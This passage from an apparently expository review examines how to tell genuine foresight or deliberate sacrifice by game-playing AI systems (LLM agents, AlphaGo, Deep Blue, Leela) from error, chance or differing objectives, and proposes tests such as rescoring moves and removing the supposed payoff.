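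If both players choose a quantity of 5, the game's *Nash equilibrium*, each earns 25 and neither can gain by changing alone. If both choose 3.75, each earns about 28.1, but either could earn more for one round by raising its quantity. Cooperation is therefore worthwhile only if earnings in later rounds also matter.

Yao and colleagues found that agents told to consider only the current round settled at the Nash equilibrium. When the goal covered several rounds and the prompt encouraged cooperation, agents often cooperated. In one game, both players began at 5. In the second round, one dropped to 4, which lowered its earnings from 25 points to 24. The other followed, and by round five both had reached 3.75. The initial concession led to a gain of about 3.1 points a round once both players cooperated.

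Cooperation broke down near the end of the game. One agent raised its quantity to 4.5 in round nine, then in the final round played the quantity that earned it the most in that round, as we would expect if the earlier restraint depended on future rounds. When the prompt left out the number of rounds, the agents' play became unstable, as if they were switching between short-term and long-term goals.

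However, the agents may not have worked out the value of a concession on their own. In a related game about bidding for a shared resource, the prompt included an explanation that lower bids would help everyone, along with advice to signal cooperation, match low bids and punish high ones. Agents that had a long-term goal but no such advice recognized that the game would repeat, yet changed their choices only slowly. A longer stated horizon gave the agents a reason to cooperate, and the advice probably helped them work out how to do so.

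### Reported sacrifices in poker and Pokémon

In *Implicit Strategic Optimization*, Xia, Tian and colleagues (2026) report training language models to make deliberate sacrifices. A separate network learns to estimate the long-term value of each action, and the game-playing model trains on those estimates instead of immediate results. The trained poker player won more money over 10,000 hands than any of the systems they compared it with.

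A poker action counts as a "strategic sacrifice" if a shallow evaluator gives it a negative immediate value but it later brings a positive return. The evaluator rated 12.8% of the trained model's actions as immediately losing, and 61% of those later brought a positive return. For a player trained with PPO, the figures were 5.6% and 44.5%.

The difference suggests the trained model was better at choosing moves that the evaluator underrated. But the evaluator may misjudge good bluffs, in which case the model gave up nothing. Luck also affects every hand, so a good result later does not mean the action caused it or that another action would have done worse. Replaying the same situations with different actions would help separate these possibilities.

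The Pokémon examples depend even more on interpretation. In one battle, the trained player's Tauros attacked the opponent's Snorlax, and both fainted on the same turn. Xia and colleagues describe this as sacrificing Tauros to remove the opponent's main route to victory. But Tauros used Body Slam, which does not harm its user. Snorlax can learn Self-Destruct, which knocks out its user and badly damages its target, so the opponent may have chosen the exchange. The trained player won the battle, but the win does not show that it planned to lose Tauros.

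### A Risk tournament with newer models

Newer models have also competed at Risk, a board game that lasts many turns. In Ekne's (2026) tournament, reported in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Live Strategic Agents*, a player had to control 65% of the territories to win. Each model had 90 seconds to plan a turn and 90 seconds to carry it out. Gemini 3.1 Pro won 20 of the 32 games, GPT-5.1 won six, Claude Opus 4.7 won four and Kimi K2.6 won two.

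Gemini explicitly mentioned the end goal in 58.5% of its plans, and no other model did so in more than 3.1%. Models gained an average of 5.2 territories on turns when their plans mentioned the goal and 4.1 on other turns. Most of the plans that mentioned the goal were Gemini's, so this difference partly reflects Gemini's better play overall and does not show that Gemini won because it kept the distant goal in mind.

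Ekne then separated planning from play. Each model wrote plans as before, but one cheaper model, Gemini 3 Flash, carried them all out. GPT-5.5 replaced GPT-5.1 as OpenAI's planner. Claude's plans won ten games, Gemini's and GPT-5.5's won eight each, and Kimi's won six, differences that chance could easily produce. Gemini's original lead may therefore have come largely from carrying out its turns well under time pressure, although a test of only 32 games could have missed moderate differences in planning.

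A model could win at Risk by working through long sequences of attacks, by judging positions accurately one step ahead, or by making better use of the time limit, so winning does not measure look-ahead depth either. Ekne analyzed the plans the models wrote down, not the reasoning behind them. Chen and colleagues' method could help distinguish these possibilities, but it requires the complete written reasoning, which the proprietary Google, OpenAI and Anthropic models in their tournament did not provide.

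## How to tell foresight from error, chance or a different goal

Winning a game doesn't show why the player made a particular move. In the fifth game of AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol, AlphaGo had a good chance to save a group of its stones, but it chose a different exchange at moves 58 and 59, and the group died. Fan Hui, a professional player who contributed to AlphaGo's development, later studied the program's data. Fan says in *Challenge Match* that AlphaGo's estimated chance of winning barely changed when it lost the stones.

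AlphaGo then gained territory at the bottom of the board with a move that would have failed before the exchange. By move 68, it estimated its chance of winning at above 70%. Fan suggests that this gain may have been compensation for a sacrifice, but he also thinks AlphaGo may have missed a chance to settle the game at once. Lee made a serious mistake at move 79, partly, in Fan's view, because capturing the stones had made him feel he was ahead. AlphaGo may have sacrificed the group for a later gain, or it may have made an error that was too small to lose it the game and that happened to mislead Lee.

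### Giving up points to secure the win

AlphaGo's training rewarded winning and ignored the margin. In an example from Irpan (2016), one move wins by 1 point 90% of the time and another wins by 10 points 80% of the time. AlphaGo would pick the first, safer move because it compares only the chances of winning. If every loss is by one point, the safer move has an average margin of 0.8 points and the riskier one 7.8, so a player that maximized points would pick the riskier move.

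Commentators often judged AlphaGo's play by points. An Younggil, a professional player, called its move 80 in the first game "slack". Kierulf wondered in *Four More Games* whether AlphaGo had calculated that it was winning and was removing Lee's remaining chances in that area. The American Go E-Journal reported that AlphaGo's estimate of its winning chances was high from the middle of the second game, when commentators could not tell who was ahead. Google described the fifth game as close until the end, although AlphaGo's estimate had reached 92% by move 144.

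Morandin, Amato and colleagues (2019), in *SAI*, explain why a program like this gives points away. They model the chance of winning as

P(win) = 1 / (1 + exp[−β(L + x)])

Here L is the expected lead in points, β is how certain that lead is, and x is any bonus given to the player. With β = 1 and no bonus, a player's chance of winning falls from 73% to 27% when it goes from one point ahead to one point behind. If its lead instead shrinks from ten points to eight, also a two-point loss, its chance falls only from 99.995% to 99.97%. Small errors in the program's estimates can easily hide a difference that small.

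Morandin and colleagues' program, SAI, can be set to give more weight to points. It then averages its chance of winning over a range of imaginary point penalties, from none up to the penalty that would make the game even. In tests on a 9-by-9 board, SAI played White against a weak opponent. Without the penalties it won 97.2% of its games, by an average of 7.5 points. With them it won 96.5%, by an average of 16.6 points. The networks were the same in both cases, so the change of goal accounts for the extra points.

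Two strong amateurs also examined 40 unlabeled games, 20 won by SAI with its new goal and 20 won by Leela Zero, an open-source program modeled on AlphaGo Zero. They found no suboptimal moves by the winner in 18 of SAI's wins and 11 of Leela Zero's. Because the programs differ in more than their goals, this comparison isolates the effect of the goal less well than the one above, but it covers the odd moves themselves.

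Playing for points reduces wins more when the opponent is equally strong. When SAI played White against itself, a stronger version of the new goal raised its average winning margin from 8.9 to 16.5 points but cut its win rate from 69% to 51%. *SAI, a Sensible Artificial Intelligence that plays Go* (2018) had warned that a program maximizing the average score could prefer a small chance of a huge win to a near-certain win by half a point.

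*Leela Zero Score* (Pasqualini, Morandin and colleagues, 2022) describes a Go program trained to maximize its score margin. The program lost 14 of 15 games to a strong amateur. In balanced positions it repeatedly attacked to widen the margin instead of accepting a narrow win, and it did not seem to sacrifice a few stones for a better result later. Its training stalled early, so its goal may not fully explain its weakness. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019) describes how another Go program, KataGo, adds a bonus for points to the value of winning. The bonus levels off at large margins.

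AlphaGo's "slack" moves gave up points locally, but they may have lost nothing by the measure it was maximizing. An observer therefore needs to know what a system maximizes before deciding that it has made a sacrifice. But a different goal doesn't rule out foresight. If Kierulf's guess about move 80 is right, AlphaGo gave up points to prevent trouble later.

### A bug mistaken for deep thought

In the first game of his 1997 match against IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, Garry Kasparov had a winning position when the computer made a puzzling 44th move with its rook. Deep Blue's team resigned after Kasparov's reply. In Nate Silver's book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's designers, explains that a bug left the program unable to choose a move, so it made a random one.

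According to Silver, Kasparov's team examined a more natural rook move that evening and found that it would also have lost, about 20 moves later. They took this as a sign that Deep Blue had seen that far ahead. But in a lost position every alternative eventually loses, so an analyst who searches long enough can find a reason many moves ahead to reject any of them.

Campbell's account is a recollection published 15 years after the match. Silver also suggests that the move unsettled Kasparov in the second game. Kasparov has denied this, but the dispute has no bearing on how Deep Blue chose the move. A record of the program's calculations at the time would be much better evidence of that than any analysis of the position.

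### Moves aimed at a weaker opponent

Leela Chess Zero also plays *odds games*, in which it starts with fewer pieces than a human opponent. The Lichess community blog post *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* describes Leela retreating a knight to avoid an exchange, even though this worsened its position. An opponent of Leela's own strength would probably punish the retreat, but it often works against people. Leela also chooses pawn structures that its opponents are unlikely to have played before.

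By the same reasoning, whether investing is right in the take-or-invest example can depend on the opponent. Suppose the opponent can block the payoff of 10 by finding the correct reply. At γ = 0.9, the payoff is worth 3.49 at the start, so investing beats taking if the opponent misses the reply more than 57% of the time. If the opponent never misses it, investing is worth −1. An engine that assumes the best reply would rate the investment as a mistake in both cases.

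This explanation probably does not apply to AlphaGo's odd moves. Yudkowsky (2016) points out in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins* that AlphaGo trained against itself and so probably played Lee as if he were another copy of AlphaGo.

### Plans written after the game

Alexander Alekhine, a world chess champion, described one of his endgame wins as a six-part plan that began with exchanging a pair of rooks and took about 30 moves. *The Longest Plan In Chess*, an article on Chess.com, reports that the chess teacher Mark Dvoretsky doubted this account. White could easily have stopped the plan at its first stage by advancing a pawn, and Dvoretsky thought Alekhine had constructed the plan when he wrote up the game for a book.

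David Bronstein, a grandmaster, had a similar suspicion about "logical games" in general. The person who describes such a game is often its winner, who presents what happened as what he intended. (Bronstein himself divided a win by Vasily Smyslov into five phases, which took about 20 moves.)

Neither objection proves that Alekhine had no plan, since a player can intend something that the opponent could have prevented. A prediction made during the game would be better evidence than a plan written after a win, which already fits the result, because the prediction could turn out wrong. Tinsley made such a prediction when he warned that Schaeffer would regret Chinook's tenth move.

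People tell such stories about machines too. *The Longest Plan In Chess* describes a game in which Hikaru Nakamura, with help from the engine Rybka, defended a blocked position against Stockfish. He moved a bishop back and forth for 31 consecutive moves. On move 115 he opened the position himself, because Rybka showed that White would otherwise gain an advantage by advancing a pawn to g4. The article suggests that if Stockfish had started preparing that advance on move 40, it had carried out a 75-move plan.

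Rybka's assessment shows only that the advance had become a threat by move 115. Stockfish searches again before each move, so it could have shuffled its pieces until one arrangement happened to make the advance work. Stockfish's recorded lines of play from moves 40 to 115 would show when the advance first appeared and whether it remained in later lines.

### One choice fits many goals and horizons

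Even a deliberate choice says little about a player's objective horizon unless the observer knows what the player wants. Suppose the player invests, losing 1 when it could have gained 1. If the payoff is 10 after ten steps, investing is worth more than taking when

−1 + 10γ¹⁰ > 1

so γ must be above about 0.85. With other goals, the same choice fits other horizons:

| What the player wants | Values of γ at which it invests |
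|---|---|
| A payoff worth 3 after ten steps | Above 0.96 |
| A payoff worth 10 after ten steps | Above 0.85 |
| A payoff worth 100 after ten steps | Above 0.68 |
| An extra reward worth 3 for the act of investing | Any value, including 0 |

An observer who stops watching before the payoff sees only the −1 reward and then zeros. If the observer assumes there are no other rewards, investing looks worse than taking at every value of γ. The observer would then have to conclude that the player made a mistake or liked investing for its own sake.

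*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to infer a reward function from behavior, faces the same ambiguity. Ng and Russell (2000) pointed out in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that every policy is optimal if every reward is zero, so a reward function of all zeros fits any behavior. In a less trivial example, potential-based shaping gives a myopic player 2.49 immediately for investing, and the player makes the same choice as a farsighted one waiting for the 10.

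The ambiguity is worse if the player can make mistakes. *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) shows that many combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it can explain the same behavior. A player that invests might want the 10 and choose well, or want to avoid it and always choose the worst option for that goal. Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't reliably select the true one, so the observer has to add assumptions about what the player wants or how it chooses.

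Watching more choices helps if the observer changes the right thing. Suppose the player is indifferent between taking and investing when a payoff worth B arrives after n steps, so that Bγⁿ = 2. Now double the payoff, and suppose the player becomes indifferent when the delay is h steps longer. Then 2Bγⁿ⁺ʰ = 2, and dividing one equation by the other gives

γʰ = ½

The extra delay equals the half-life of a reward, and the observer can find it without knowing B. A player with γ = 0.9 accepts delays of up to 15 steps for a payoff of 10 and up to 21 steps for a payoff of 20. Because delays come in whole steps, the observer can infer from this six-step difference only that the half-life is between five and seven steps, so γ is between about 0.87 and 0.91.

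This works even if the player gets some reward from investing itself, as long as that reward isn't enough to decide the choice. It assumes that the player values a doubled payoff twice as much, and that it has learned or been told about each new payoff and delay. It also measures only the objective horizon, so a player that searches 22 moves ahead would give the same answers as a one-step player with exact values.

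### How much a win should change the estimate

The following numbers are invented. Suppose an observer sees an odd move and thinks there is a 20% chance that it came from foresight and an 80% chance that it was an error. A player wins 80% of the time after a farsighted move and 50% of the time after an error. If the player wins, the chance that the move was farsighted becomes

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.16 / 0.56 ≈ 29%

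The win raises the estimate by only nine percentage points, because players often win after making errors too. A loss would lower it to 9%, although even a farsighted player loses one game in five.

If farsighted moves pass a test 90% of the time and errors pass it 20% of the time, a pass is 4.5 times as likely under foresight as under error. It raises the estimated probability of foresight from 29% to 64%. A failure would instead lower the probability from 29% to 5%. Passing a second, equally accurate test would raise it from 64% to 89%, but only if the two tests' mistakes were independent. Two engines that misjudge the same blocked position do not provide independent evidence.

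The win is even weaker evidence of foresight if the player is much stronger than its opponent. If the player wins 95% of the time after a farsighted move and 90% after an error, a win raises the estimated probability that the move was farsighted from 20% to just 21%. If the observer knows of the move only from a collection of won games, the win adds no evidence, since every move in the collection, farsighted or not, comes from a won game.

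### Rescoring the move and removing the payoff

The most direct check is to have a stronger engine score the move and its main alternative at increasing depths. A sacrifice that prepares a later gain should score badly at first, then improve once the search reaches that gain. A sacrifice caused by the horizon effect should score well at a shallow depth, then badly once the search reaches the postponed loss.

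This test can fail if the engine has a different goal from the player or assumes a stronger opponent than the player faced. The engine can also misjudge certain kinds of moves, as Rybka did with AlphaZero's bishop sacrifice.

A good score also does not show how the player found the move. To learn that, an observer needs the player's own estimates from the time of the move. When AlphaGo lost its stones in the fifth game, its estimated chance of winning stayed steady, so it did not rate the loss as a disaster. A modern engine could check whether AlphaGo was right. If the engine rated the alternative much higher, the steady estimate would show only that AlphaGo had failed to recognize a better move.

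Another test is to remove the suspected payoff while keeping the immediate position as similar as possible. In take-or-invest, one would lower the payoff gradually from 10. A player with γ = 0.9 and correct information about the new payoffs should stop investing when the payoff falls below 5.74. A player that invests out of habit, or favours the move for its own sake, will keep investing below that point.

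In chess, shifting one distant pawn might make the expected attack fail, but it could also change other things that matter to the player, so a different choice of move wouldn't prove foresight. If the player still makes the same move, that doesn't rule out foresight's influence in training, because the move may be a habit the network learned from the later payoff. Retraining the network in the changed game would show whether the habit depends on that payoff, but the retrained network would be a different player from the one that made the original move.

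Together, the two tests distinguish explanations that either test alone would confuse:

| Explanation | Stronger engine's score as depth grows | Choice after removing the supposed payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Foresight | Low, then high | Changes |
| Pushing a loss past the search limit | High, then low | Stays the same |
| Random fallback after a bug | No regular pattern | Changes only by chance |
| Maximizing the chance of winning | Low in points, steady in winning chances | Stays the same |
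| Exploiting a weaker opponent | Low at every depth if the engine assumes best replies | Changes |

These patterns should appear in simple cases. But a sacrifice whose payoff lies beyond the engine's search range will score low at every depth, just like a sacrifice aimed at a weaker opponent. Playing the move against opponents of different strengths would distinguish the two.

### Counting the moves that failed

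Famous examples of apparent foresight are usually successes. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes a game in which AlphaGo played six stones in a row along the second line from the edge. Go players traditionally consider this a losing way to play because it earns little territory and strengthens the opponent. AlphaGo gained only 4 points of territory, but it kept White's stones apart and gradually built a winning advantage. DeepMind published the game as an example of AlphaGo's innovations, so it does not show how often such moves fail.

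A fair count of odd moves would use a definition chosen before anyone looks at the results. It might include every move that a panel of strong players rates as inferior in a random sample of wins and losses. In their blind comparison, Morandin and colleagues rightly sampled games at random and hid which program had played them. But they included only games that the programs had won, which suited their purpose of counting wasted points but could not show how often an odd move leads to a loss.

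A 60% win rate after odd moves also means little if the player wins just as often after ordinary moves from equally good positions. The positions need to match because AlphaGo gave away points mainly when it was already ahead, so the moves that did so would have an excellent record even if none of them helped it win.

A count can still obscure rare foresight. If a player made one deep sacrifice for every 50 errors, the average would look poor. The count gives a starting estimate of how likely the player's next odd move is to be foresight, like the 20% in the invented example.

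### Inferring planning depth from moves

Researchers can also estimate how far ahead a player looks by fitting models to many of its choices. A 2023 study by van Opheusden and colleagues did this for people playing four-in-a-row, using the fitted model to infer their hidden search trees. The version with a search tree predicted people's moves consistently better than a myopic version did, and the inferred search depth increased with expertise. Chen and colleagues later adapted the model to study language models, and found that the myopic version predicted their moves better.

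Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2022) applied this approach to programs trained like AlphaZero, in *Comparing Machine and Human Learning in a Planning Task of Intermediate Complexity*. The programs' planning depth and value estimates both improved during training. Both contributed to playing strength, but the quality of the policy, which suggests moves for the search to consider, contributed most.

A player's search depth is hard to separate from its value estimates using its moves alone. Suppose a one-step player correctly values the position after investing at 3.87, and a researcher fits a model that scores every unfinished line as zero. The model can reproduce the player's investments only if it searches at least 11 moves deep, so the researcher would estimate a depth of 11 for a player that looks one move ahead.

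*Model recovery* is a partial safeguard. The researcher simulates players of known depth, fits the models to their moves, and checks that the right model scores best. Chen and colleagues did this. The check can show that the method distinguishes between the candidate models, but the real player may choose moves in a way that none of them describes.

Intervening inside a network reduces this guesswork. If changing only the information about a later move changes the present choice, as it did in Leela, then the network was using that information. But the change may put the network into a state that never arises in play, so the Sokoban experiments compared their results with random changes of similar size. A successful intervention also doesn't show whether the network was right to value the later move, so interventions work best alongside rescoring.

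### Does "strategic" require a plan?

Some writers would call a move strategic if its distant consequences explain it, regardless of how the player chose it. Yudkowsky argues that as chess programs improved, quirks such as a tendency to move the queen stopped being useful explanations of their moves, and the best remaining prediction was that a program would play whatever leads to a win. He compares such a program to a time machine that checks the future and outputs a winning move, but acknowledges that real programs compute their moves in ordinary ways.

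This view fits players like TD-Gammon, which responded to final results without working through the moves that led there. It also helps an observer who can't inspect the system. But it works only while the player makes almost no mistakes. Yudkowsky wrote most of his essay before AlphaGo lost the fourth game, and then added that some of its moves that looked stupid really were stupid. He also suggested that AlphaGo's tendency to play apparently close games might come from its search method. Kierulf used the search method to explain move 87, saying that averaging made a futile threat look attractive. An observer who asked only which moves lead to a win would not have expected that threat.

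Other researchers reserve words such as "strategic" for systems that represent a plan. Bush and colleagues, for example, required their Sokoban network to form, evaluate and act on plans before they called its behavior planning. Researchers can use that standard to distinguish a player with a plan from one that repeats a profitable habit. As a definition of "strategic", however, it would exclude a player that looks only one step ahead using exact values, even though planning could not improve that player's moves.

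The two kinds of player behave differently when the game changes. Suppose the payoff of 10 disappears after both have learned to invest. A player that works through all ten steps, and is told the new rules, will take the 1 on its next turn. A temporal-difference learner with a learning rate of 1 lowers its estimates working backward one position at a time, just as it raised them, so it will invest ten more times before it stops. A network that is no longer being trained may keep investing indefinitely.
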